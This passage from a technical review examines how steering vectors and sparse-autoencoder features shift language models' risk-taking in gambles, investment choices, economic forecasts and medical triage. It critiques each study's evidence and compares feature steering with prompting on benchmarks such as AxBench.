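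The word-list vector barely changed the model's choices, even at its best layer. Both vectors fitted to behaviour made the model take more gambles when added and fewer when subtracted. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the researchers plot the shifts without giving averages. They also chose the best layer using the same four gambles, and compared the vectors with one another but not with random directions.

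The best layers for choices were 41 for the word list and 39 for the other two, close to the end of a 42-layer model. An edit this late may act almost directly on the answer letter. The published example prompt lists the gamble as option A, and the paper does not mention reversing the order in this test. If the gamble always came first, a vector that only made the answer "A" more likely would appear to increase risk-taking. The regression used one-word reactions to single gambles, with no option letters, so this explanation is less likely but still possible. The smaller Gemma-2-2B took the gamble every time in all four choices, and no vector changed that. This result may also reflect a bias towards the letter A if the gamble was always listed first.

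Four gambles also can't distinguish a taste for risk from indifference to value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses a better measure, plotting the probability of gambling against pG − S, where the gamble pays G with probability p and the alternative pays S for certain. An edit that shifts this curve sideways changes how much extra expected value the gamble must offer before the model takes it, while one that flattens the curve makes the model less sensitive to value. In people, anger raises risk-taking and fear lowers it, but the study found that inducing these emotions had uneven effects across four open models.

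*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar range of choices with an SAE on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The model chooses between a sure 50 tokens and an even chance of n tokens or nothing, with n between 10 and 180. A player who cares only about expected value switches to the gamble at n = 100. Gambling at n = 80 means accepting 10 fewer tokens on average in exchange for more variance. Gambling at n = 40 is a mistake, because even the winning prize is smaller than the sure amount. A steered model that gambled at 80 but not at 40 would have become risk-seeking while still comparing the payoffs correctly. Fan and colleagues report that a feature for attitudes to risk changed the model's choices, and that a linear probe gave finer control over the degree of risk aversion.

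### Ratings and words

To test judgement, Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma to rate the riskiness of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, from 1 to 7. The vector fitted to choices shifted the ratings most, both when added and when subtracted. When subtracted, the word-list vector shifted the ratings more than the price-based vector did, even though it had little effect on choices. In Gemma-2-2B, steering changed the ratings but none of the choices. A change in a model's risk ratings is therefore poor evidence that its choices will also change.

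Steering ratings worked best at layer 2 with the word list, layer 28 with the price-based vector and layer 8 with the choice-based vector, all earlier than the best layers for steering choices. Zhu and colleagues compare this with human psychology, where perception comes before decision. The answer format may also contribute to the difference, since the model gave ratings as digits and choices as letters.

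To examine how the model talks about risk, the researchers steered its final layer while it completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". When they added the choice-based vector, the model described stealing a cable connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than other thefts. When they subtracted it, the model said that this "is not ethical". Other completions fit this pattern less well. For example, steering towards risk produced a longer warning about cheating than steering away from it did. The evidence consists of word clouds and selected examples, without a score.

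Walsh and Barkett's direction left the median wager unchanged, and the median change in risk-profile score in the same experiment was also zero. The average score fell slightly at the larger positive strengths but did not clearly rise when they reversed the sign.

### A risk-aversion feature in investment choices

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, steered investment choices with individual SAE features. They used Gemma-2-9B with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features at layer 20. The November 2026 version of the paper starts from 46 economic topics, including risk aversion, hedging and inflation. A language model wrote short phrases about each topic, and the researchers recorded how active every feature was on them. They scored each pairing of topic k and feature j as

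sₖⱼ = Aₖⱼ × (share of feature j's above-average activity that falls on topic k)

where Aₖⱼ is the feature's average activation on the topic's phrases. Suppose that a feature averages 6 on risk aversion, 2 on hedging and 0 on the other 44 topics. Its overall average is about 0.2, so about 76% of its above-average activity falls on risk aversion, and its score there is about 4.6. Each feature went to its highest-scoring topic. After dropping features that were too unspecific or too weak, the researchers had 7,278 left.

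They checked the assignments by steering the model while it named three economic concepts. Steering with the features for derivatives produced words such as "option" and "call". This confirms that steering changes what the model talks about, which is a weaker result than changing its decisions.

For the investment test, the researchers chose one feature from the risk-aversion group, partly for its Neuronpedia label, "avoidance and caution in various contexts". They added the feature's direction at every token of a prompt that made the model choose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index and US Treasuries. The probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly with the dose. A choice between a start-up and a municipal bond fund showed the same pattern, and doses set on one wording worked almost unchanged on two others.

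Part of that smoothness comes from how Chen and colleagues set the dose. They picked a target probability q for the safe option and computed

a = (log(q / (1 − q)) − L) / g

where L is the log-odds of the safe option without steering, and g is how much the log-odds rise per unit of dose. If the model gives Treasuries a probability of 0.2 and the target is 0.6, the log-odds must rise by 1.79. With g = 0.02, the dose is 90. A direction with a tenth of the influence would simply get a dose of 900. Many directions could therefore produce a similar curve, at least for small shifts, and the paper reports no random directions of the same length that would show whether this feature does better.

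An earlier version of the paper steered three other features and gives the results of 100 replies at each dose.

| Feature and dose | Share of money in the S&P 500 | Replies choosing a bond fund over a start-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.45% | 2% |
| Financial risk, −100 | 47.50% | 0% |
| Financial risk, +100 | 29.55% | 28% |
| Financial performance, −100 | 27.20% | 37% |
| Financial performance, +100 | 54.95% | 0% |
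| Wealth and success, −100 | 29.15% | 16% |
| Wealth and success, +100 | 50.25% | 0% |

The financial-risk feature moved the allocation in the expected direction, although doses between −25 and −75 hardly changed it. The performance feature moved the allocation more, by nearly 28 points between the extremes, compared with 18 for the risk feature. The performance feature may have made the model expect better returns from shares without changing its tolerance for losses. Shares usually offer a higher expected return than Treasuries but carry more risk, so the allocation could change for either reason. The lottery in the altruism study, which held expected value constant, would distinguish between these explanations.

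Chen and colleagues checked for general damage by steering the risk-aversion feature while the model answered two questions that caution should not affect. One compared two projects with identical risk and net present values of $12 million and $7 million. The other asked whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates increase. The model answered both correctly at every dose. Treasuries were option 2 in the investment question, so a feature that only promoted the token "2" would have looked like caution. The project question counts against this explanation because the model kept choosing the correct answer, option 1, under steering, whereas prompts asking for more caution eventually reversed its choice.

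### Forecasts and trading signals

The same researchers had Gemma read *Wall Street Journal* articles and forecast whether 14 economic variables would rise or fall. The clearest failure was the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, where the model's forecasts had a correlation of −0.40 with those of professionals. In the 2008 financial crisis, it predicted that the rate would rise, while the professionals expected a fall. It reasoned that frightened investors would buy Treasury bills and push up the rate, but heavy buying raises the price and lowers the rate.

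Chen and colleagues then added the feature most closely associated with quantitative easing, a central bank's purchase of bonds, at a dose of 100 for every article and month. The false spike disappeared and the forecast closely followed the professionals' revisions. But the researchers chose the feature knowing which way the forecast was wrong, and any edit that favoured the answer "decrease" would also have removed the spike. Applying the same dose to the other 13 forecasts would help show whether the feature corrects the reasoning or only lowers the forecast.

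The steered model also gave a better explanation, that the central bank cuts rates to support the economy. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a change in the model's stated reason may not reflect a change in its actual reason. When the researchers asked the unsteered model which topics mattered for each forecast, its answers did not correlate significantly with the features' estimated contributions for four variables, including the Treasury bill rate. The estimates are approximate, so the mismatch doesn't show whether they or the model's answers are wrong.

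The trading test used about 2.1 million overnight news alerts from 2015 to 2024. Gemma classified each as good or bad for a company's shares, and the researchers built portfolios that bought the favoured shares and bet against the others. Raising a feature for positive sentiment made Gemma call steadily more alerts good, and lowering it had the opposite effect. With the feature lowered, the alerts it still called good preceded larger gains, and the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (average return relative to volatility) rose from 4.24 to 4.51.

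The gain is modest, and the researchers tried seven doses on the same returns. More importantly for risk preference, the model only judged the news, and a fixed rule turned its answers into trades. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much risk the model would take if it had its own money to invest.

### Missed hazards in medical triage

The clearest null result comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and notes. Physicians had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an allergic reaction. The model missed 79 of these, although a linear probe on its internal states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98.

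The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 14 and found 3,695 features whose activity differed between hazardous and harmless cases. They clamped the top 20 either to their average values in correctly flagged hazards or to twice those values. They also tried directions computed by subtracting the average state in missed hazards from the average state in flagged ones.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Flagged hazards lost (of 65) |
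|---|---|---|
| Hazard features, 1 or 2 times the average | 0 | 0 |
| Random features | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged-minus-missed direction, layer 22, dose 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Flagged-minus-missed direction, layer 22, dose 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Flagged-minus-missed direction, layer 23, dose 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Flagged-minus-missed direction, layer 23, dose 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random direction, dose 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, dose 5 | 3 | 9 |

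Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the SAE edit. A simpler explanation is that the features, which were chosen because they distinguish hazards from harmless cases, may have been about equally active in flagged and missed hazards. Clamping them to their average in flagged hazards would then have little effect on the missed ones. The features also may not represent danger very well. Most of the hazards came from a set written by a physician, while most of the harmless cases came from real patient messages. A probe that recognised only which set a case came from would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

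The SAE was weak. The researchers trained it on about 63,000 token states from the same 400 cases, and an average token activated 1,455 features, far more than in the dictionary for Claude. It is also odd that the edit had no effect at all, because it discarded the reconstruction error, and that alone should have changed a few replies. Strengthening the edit until it garbled the text would have confirmed that it affected the output, but the experiment stopped at twice the average. The result is good evidence against this particular edit but much weaker evidence against SAE steering in general.

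The directions built from the model's own successes and failures did better, as in the betting experiments. But even the strongest steering left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected, and the researchers ran out of computing time before testing random directions at that strength. They also built and tested the directions on the same cases. They do not report whether steering produced false alarms among the 256 harmless cases, which it would if it simply made the model more likely to recommend urgent care.

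Some of the "corrections" may also be changes in wording. A program scored the replies by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed replies that recommended the same action in other words, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. With a broader list of phrases, the program counted 105 hazards as flagged by the unsteered model instead of 65. The model had therefore already recommended action in about half of the apparent misses, and an edit that changed only its phrasing could count as a correction.

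## Whether a feature's label and activity predict its effect

In the medical triage experiment, clamping features that distinguished hazards from harmless cases changed none of the missed answers. Researchers usually choose features similarly, by when they are active or by a label that summarises that activity. Public catalogues contain features labelled as gambling, and someone wanting a more cautious model might start with one of those.

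### What a gambling label is based on

Neuronpedia lists a feature of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the label "phrases related to gambling and risky decisions". GPT-4o-mini wrote the label from passages marked with the feature's activation on each token. The feature is active on 0.057% of tokens. The token it promotes most is "gamble", well ahead of "Catch" and "Gamble".

The label and the promoted tokens agree, but the agreement means little here. This SAE reads GPT-2's state before the first layer, when it contains only the current token and its position, so the feature can detect a word such as "gamble" but not whether anyone in the text is taking a risk. GPT-2 also uses the same table of vectors to encode tokens and to score them at the output, so a direction that detects "gamble" will tend to promote "gamble" under the logit lens.

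A second feature comes from the Llama Scope dictionary for layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B. Its Neuronpedia label, also written by GPT-4o-mini, is "elements related to gambling, addiction, and purchase transactions". The tokens the feature promotes include "bolt", "Tide" and the Russian word for "year", which have no obvious connection with gambling, though the feature could still influence a bet through later layers. The label is based entirely on the passages that activate the feature, and its mixture of three topics suggests that no single topic fitted them all. Neither entry shows how changing the feature affects a model's choices.

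### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues measure separately how well a feature's promoted tokens match its input and its effect on the output. They start from the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly and compute

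P = (1 − r/V) p

Here r is the rank of the highest-ranked token from the list, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so for any token with a realistic chance of being selected, the score is almost exactly the gain in probability.

Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

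Arad and colleagues then discarded features with an output score below 0.1. On a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2, this raised Gemma-2-9B's average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). The paper reports a larger gain of two to three times because it uses the benchmark's original SAE results as its baseline, and those were lower than these unfiltered scores. Even a threshold of 0.01 removes about 60% of features, which may include the one for the concept a user needs.

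The output score tests whether a feature promotes its own list of tokens. For a risk feature, the relevant output is the bet, so a researcher would have to measure how the feature changes the probability of betting more or stopping.

### Why activity can't determine the effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, estimate such a change from the gradient g, which describes how sensitive the chosen output is to each number in the state. Adding a direction d at a small dose a changes the output by about

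a (d · g)

The gradient takes one backward pass through the model, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights.

Recorded behaviour alone can't supply this information. In the worked example, the two-number model's tendency to bet depends on the score 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂. If h₂ is 1 in every recorded round, a different model with the score 0.8h₁ + 5h₂ − 5.6 would have had the same chance of betting in all those rounds. Yet adding (0, 1) to the state lowers the first model's score by 0.6 and raises the second's by 5. No correlation, probe or test based only on the recorded rounds can tell the two models apart.

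Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for edits that go outside the range of variation in the data. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside that range. However, they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and a larger, more varied set would cover more directions.

The gradient was tested on four model-SAE pairs, from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, by removing single features and recording how the probability of the answer changed. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below 50% probably because it often predicted no change. It read only the last token, so it missed features active earlier in the prompt.

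In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method had ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second edit was only a quarter as large.

### One feature at several doses

A gradient describes the effect of small edits, but a feature may act differently at the larger doses that steering often needs. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the dose and compared single features, groups of features and random directions. They used one public SAE for each of three models: Qwen3-1.7B (32,000 features), Gemma-2-2B (16,000) and Llama-3.1-8B (65,000).

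One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model said it had no thoughts or feelings. The researchers steered this feature while Qwen answered eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 replies at each dose. A dose of 500 is about a third of the typical length of the model's state (about 1,577).

| Dose | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
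|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, Qwen began to describe itself as deep in contemplation, and disclaimers did not stay frequent, as they should have if the feature simply produced them. Most of these replies soon repeated their own phrases, and only 12 of the 96 passed the researchers' test for normal text.

In Gemma, which provides a cleaner case, steering a similar feature at a dose of −200 reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. About 89% of the steered replies passed the same test. The feature's label described when it was active in ordinary text but did not indicate the shift to "we".

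It is unclear how common such switches are. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features with 12,000 replies and confirmed no further case, but Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the doses where its style changed. Standard checks for loops and very short replies missed much of this damage, and detected no failures at some doses where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

Testing features one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Qwen still wrote sensible recipes when the researchers subtracted any one of three features at a dose of 500. When they subtracted all three, 7 of 72 replies kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. Random directions that distorted the state by about the same amount produced 6 such replies in 2,400. Five other groups of three features produced none in 360 attempts, although they damaged the text in other ways.

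On Llama, part of the group effect came from the size of the edit. Subtracting the group made 20.8% of replies to ordinary tasks degenerate, while subtracting one feature with a similar overall push made 12.5% degenerate, a difference that could be chance. Random directions of that size made none degenerate. This comparison is stronger evidence that feature directions have a specific effect than that combining them has a special effect.

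Steering also needs to be tested with both positive and negative doses, because testing only one sign can make an influential feature appear to have no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which a learned direction pointed almost opposite to the true feature. The matching procedure ignored the sign and counted this as a good match. Steering in the direction assumed to turn the feature on then pushed the output below zero, where the model cuts it off, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

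### Predicting errors and correcting them

Multiple-choice questions allow a more exact test because each has a right answer. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on eight question sets. They took features from Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 entries, at two layers of each model. Features active at the end of the prompt distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.715.

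Such features may detect the format of a question rather than the model's difficulty with it. The researchers therefore scored each feature on how much its activity depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and surface properties of the text such as length and topic. They rejected any feature above the 80th percentile on one of these scores and required consistent evidence from at least two question sets. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed. The researchers then ranked these further and checked whether each direction pointed towards the right or the wrong answer letter, which left 55 for the main experiment.

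The researchers set each feature to zero or to its average value, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations, on up to ten questions where it was most active. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features that were active in the same tests. The table combines results from editing features in the question text and in the options. The margin is the model's score for the right letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter.

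| Outcome | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Edits tested | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 35 | 8 |
| Right answers spoiled | 36 | 13 |

The selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers and the random ones 0.058%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the selected features also made as many right answers wrong as they corrected. The effect rose steadily with dose in only 51.8% of feature-question pairs, and its direction was unstable when the researchers reordered the options or changed the template. After they adjusted for the size of the edit, the selected features' advantage over random ones in moving the margin remained clear only for edits to the options.

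At the last token of the prompt, random features moved the margin more than the selected ones (0.237 against 0.154). The researchers also adapted HalluSAE, another team's method for finding features linked to false answers. Its features changed the margin there by 1.76 on average, but they did not correct reliably more answers, and 95.5% of them failed the format and text screen. A feature can therefore predict mistakes and strongly influence the answer without being useful for correcting mistakes.

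The same screen would be useful for betting, where a feature for option numbers or large amounts can pass for a preference.

### Necessity depends on the layer and the dictionary

Labels are easiest to check for features that represent a single word, because the correct label is that word and removing the feature should lower the word's score. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six models. For the removal tests, they selected features whose directions clearly matched one token's encoding and compared them with control features from the same SAE that had similar average activation.

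In 178 of 208 layer tests, removing a single-token feature lowered its token's score significantly more than removing a control did, but the effect was often small. Across the models, removing a feature for a number lowered the number's score by 0.52 on average, which cuts its odds by about 40% if the other scores stay the same. For ordinary nouns, the score fell by 0.06, which cuts the odds by about 6%.

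The effect of a removal also depended on its depth. On Gemma-2-2B, removal in the last quarter of the layers reduced the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as removal in the first quarter, but early removals disrupted later layers more. A small change in the answer after an early removal therefore doesn't mean the rest of the computation was unaffected.

Cho and colleagues measured redundancy by checking whether the token kept roughly its previous rank at the edited layer, which would suggest that other features could compensate for the missing one. This happened for 96% to 98% of features in Llama Scope dictionaries, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. The researchers attribute the gap to how the SAEs were trained, but their main tests used Llama Scope only on Llama-based models and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so differences between the models may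 also contribute.

A comparison on Gemma-3-1B avoids that problem. The token kept its rank after 91% of removals with Gemma Scope but 68% with BatchTopK, a dictionary trained with a different rule for limiting active features. Removal had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope and 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. So even if a feature is necessary in one dictionary, its nearest counterpart in another may not be.

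*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) also found redundancy in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on the model and found fifteen features that were each much more active when one particular name was the answer. Removing one reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, from a typical margin of 3.73. With all fifteen removed, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts.

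More selective features tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). If that figure covers only the fifteen features, its 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.07, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the effects weakened substantially even where the features remained active. Finding that a feature is still active in a new game would therefore not show that it still influences the bet. For this reason, Hoang and colleagues recommend repeating the same intervention across contexts and comparing its effects.

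### Interpretability scores and better selection

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues compared whole dictionaries, whereas the audits so far concern particular features. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

The interpretability score measured how well a language model could predict which new passages would activate a feature, after describing the feature from examples. A language model also rated the text from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present, how well it followed the original instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it was zero if any rating was zero.

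The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where 50% would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, but there was no clear relationship among those with 160 or more. Because the study ranks SAEs by their average scores, it doesn't show how well the quality of a feature's label predicts steering within a single SAE.

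The researchers then looked for features that change the model's confidence in its next token. With their preferred setting, the score is

ΔC = log p(before) − log p(after)

where each p is the probability of whichever token is most likely at that moment. If amplifying a feature raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔC is −1.1. They favoured features with large changes in either direction. The table gives average steering scores out of 2.

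| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selection roughly doubled the scores, but they remained low. The paper reports an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, but the gains calculated from the average scores are 41%, 37% and 13%. Wang and colleagues also tested several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best, which probably inflated the result.

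After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The confidence measure does not depend on what a feature means, so it identifies features that have an effect without showing that the effect matches the label.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) is a counterexample to the case for output-based selection. Removing the output score from its selection procedure barely changed steering performance, which surprised the researchers. Their evaluation gives higher scores to text about a named concept, and a good label may help more with producing such text than with changing a decision.

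Selection can also miss relevant features. An SAE often splits one concept into several similar features, and a statistical ranking may put some of them near the top and others far down. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks: changing sentiment, reducing toxic language and resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. Using more of the top-ranked features helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off or reversed. Some sets that replaced half of the top 100 features with random picks from slightly lower ranks did better than the original 100, though with 32 random sets per test, a few would probably have done so by luck.

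The method goes down the ranking and adds each feature's nearest neighbours, measured by the angle between their directions, until the set reaches the intended size. It gives neighbours less weight the less they resemble a top-ranked feature. Adding neighbours raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method. The median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5, so this step seems to improve a ranking that already works rather than fix a bad one. For a gambling feature, the neighbours might include features for casinos, bets and financial risk. Adding them could strengthen the effect but also make it less specific.

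### AI agents as feature finders

Tan and colleagues tested whether AI agents can take over the search. Ten agents, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Kimi, each worked on 20 concepts in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote test passages, checked which features were active on them and submitted one feature per concept. The benchmark compared their choices with reference features from Neuronpedia.

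The best agent scored 92.91 (an average AUC of about 0.96) for separating passages about the concept from other passages, close to the reference score of 98.92 (about 0.99). For steering, the best agent scored 31.47 and the reference features scored 57.75. These scores correspond to gains of about 1.3 and 2.3 points on a four-point scale of how strongly the concept appears in the text.

The researchers attribute the gap to the agents being poor at finding features that influence the model. But the agents could only look up activations during the search and could not try steering, while some of the reference features came from public steering presets. The gap may therefore be due as much to choosing features by their activity as to the agents themselves.

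Some agents designed good tests. Claude Opus 5, for example, found a candidate feature for "cat" that had an activation of 33 on sentences about cats but 44 on "Copycat killer". It concluded that the feature detected the letters, and rejected the feature. On another task, the same model submitted a feature for Portuguese that was more active on an English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81), and steering with it produced no Portuguese. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a Portuguese feature that was much less active than the reference feature but steered slightly better, scoring 88.8 against 85.0.

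### Checks for a claimed risk feature

GPT-2 small is too weak to play the betting games sensibly, so the Llama feature with the gambling label is the more realistic candidate for a risk control. A researcher should run the following checks before calling it one.

1. Try passages in which the word and the idea come apart, such as "gamble" in a book title, or a reckless bet described without any gambling words. The "cat" feature failed this kind of test on "copycat".
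2. Reverse the menu, change the option labels, and ask for the amount kept instead of the amount staked. Almost all the HalluSAE features failed a screen for format and surface text, despite their strong influence on answers.
3. Measure the effect on the bet itself, with a gradient or a small edit, in games that played no part in choosing the feature. Gradients predicted the direction of an effect far more reliably than probes did.
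4. Test several doses of both signs and check the replies for repetition as well as unreadable wagers. The disclaimer feature changed its effect with the dose, and simple loop detectors missed much of the damage.
5. Compare the feature with random directions that disturb the state equally, and with other features that are active in the game. In the multiple-choice audit, random active features moved the final-token margin more than the selected ones.
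6. Remove the feature from a model that already bets boldly, first alone and then together with similar features. GPT-2 kept choosing the right name after losing fifteen features that seemed specific to the task.
7. Repeat the test with reworded games and, where possible, a second dictionary for the same model. Rewording weakened the effects of Munigety's features, and changing the dictionary changed the results on Gemma-3-1B.
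8. Use gambles with the same expected value but different variance. A change in the amount invested is not enough, as the financial-performance feature in Chen and colleagues' experiments showed.

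## Comparison with prompts and other methods, and side effects

Even a feature that passed all these checks would be worth using only if it did something simpler methods couldn't. Other ways to make a model gamble more cautiously include asking it to be careful, fine-tuning it on cautious play, and limiting how much it can stake. On general tests, SAE steering has mostly done worse than prompting, though the gap is smaller than it first seemed.

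### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues set up the standard comparison, *AXBENCH*, in January 2025. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features and tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. The steering score is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, as in Wang and colleagues' work. For each steering method and concept, they tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five others. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

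They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in text.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | AUC for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning a small edit to the state) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning small added weight matrices) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
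| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen on labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Every concept came from the label of an SAE feature, so the SAE always had a feature meant to match it, yet it scored lower than a simple difference between average states. Prompting also gained more from a larger model, rising from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B. On the 9B model, the SAE scored 0.19 and 0.14 at the two layers tested. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single direction, so the SAE's weak result comes more from its particular directions than from steering this way.

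As in the betting experiments, detecting a concept well did not necessarily mean steering it well. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving the steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE.

### Better labels

Wu and colleagues blamed the SAE's poor result partly on Neuronpedia's automatic labels. *Steering LLMs?*, a reply from May 2026, replaced these labels with users' tags for their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers counted a feature as detecting a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They paired features with the tags those features detected best, kept up to 50 pairs for each of eleven forums, and tuned the steering strength separately for each pair.

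On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. LoRA had scored 0.58 to 0.60 on that model in the original benchmark. The reply plots its scores but doesn't give exact numbers. A score of about 0.6 would be three to four times the SAE's original score.

Some of the gain probably comes from easier concepts, because prompting also improved with the new labels. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many automatic labels. Steered answers contained the concept almost as reliably as prompted ones, so most of the remaining gap between steering and prompting must come from fluency and following the instruction. When the researchers steered with a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept and none for the instruction,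 so its overall score was zero.

The researchers call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the Llama Scope dictionaries. Lee and colleagues used the same model and dictionaries for their Llama readout, so weak dictionaries may have contributed to the readout direction's failure on Llama.

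A newer method beats prompting on a narrower task. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, made models write a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives, when the prompt asked only for a question. The method compares how often each feature is active in examples of the target type (p) and in the text it starts from (q):

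j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A feature that is equally common in both sets scores 0, and one that is active 30% of the time in one and 10% in the other scores 0.047. The method then looks for a small weighted set of features that should lower the total of these scores. It rejects features that would take the model too far from ordinary text.

For five of the seven types, the best steering on Gemma-2-9B produced the right type more often than an explicit instruction did. But the method learned each type from at least 10,000 examples filtered by Qwen3.6-27B, which also judged the results. Morise also tried many steering strengths on the test topics and reports the best. A prompt that included a few of the training examples would have been a stronger baseline.

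### Prompts and rules at the slot machine

AxBench and the question task measure what a model writes about, which may not predict well how it decides. Steering had some advantage in two of the economic studies. Cook and colleagues' control vectors worked better than personas, and Chen and colleagues' risk-aversion feature damaged an unrelated answer less than prompts for caution did.

For gambling, Lee and colleagues tested an instruction stating that the game has a negative expected value and that stopping at once maximises expected value. They combined it with two betting rules, one with a fixed stake of $70 and one that let the model choose a stake of up to $70. The table gives the percentage of 100 games that ended in bankruptcy.

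| Model | Fixed stake | Free choice | Fixed stake, with instruction | Free choice, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 82 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12 | 32 | 0 | 2 |

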